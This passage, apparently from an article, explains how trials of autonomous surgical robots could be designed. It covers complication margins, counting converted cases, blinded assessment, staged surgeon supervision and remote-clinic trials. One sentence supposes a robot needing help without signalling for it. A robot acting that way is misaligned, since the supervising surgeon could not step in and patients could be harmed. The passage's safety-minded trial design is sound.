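| Autonomous cutting adds no more than 1 percentage point | 3,100 |
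| Autonomous cutting halves complications, from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |

The first option is the cheapest, but a robot could pass even if it might double the number of serious complications. That would be hard to justify for a knee replacement, where patients already have a good alternative, unless the robot had some other large benefit for them.

The researchers should count every patient in their assigned group, including those whose operation a surgeon had to finish by hand. Honl's trial left such patients out of its robot results. The main outcomes should be injuries, repeat surgery and how well patients walk after a year or two, because more accurate cuts have often not improved these. Patients with unusual anatomy should take part if the robot will later treat people like them. The software should stay the same throughout the trial, and the people who assess the patients should not know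 which mode the surgeon used.

A good trial result would justify letting the tested version of the robot make the same cuts in similar patients with a surgeon watching. Letting the surgeon leave the room would require another trial, in which a surgeon stayed close enough to return in time and researchers recorded every time the robot needed help but did not signal for it.

In a trial at a remote clinic, the comparison group should receive the best care realistically available there, which might be transfer to a distant hospital or an operation by a local doctor with remote advice. Before the trial, the robot should have succeeded in hospitals where surgeons could rescue the patient. A local ethics committee should approve the trial, and the company should commit beforehand to charging a price the clinic can afford if the robot proves to work.
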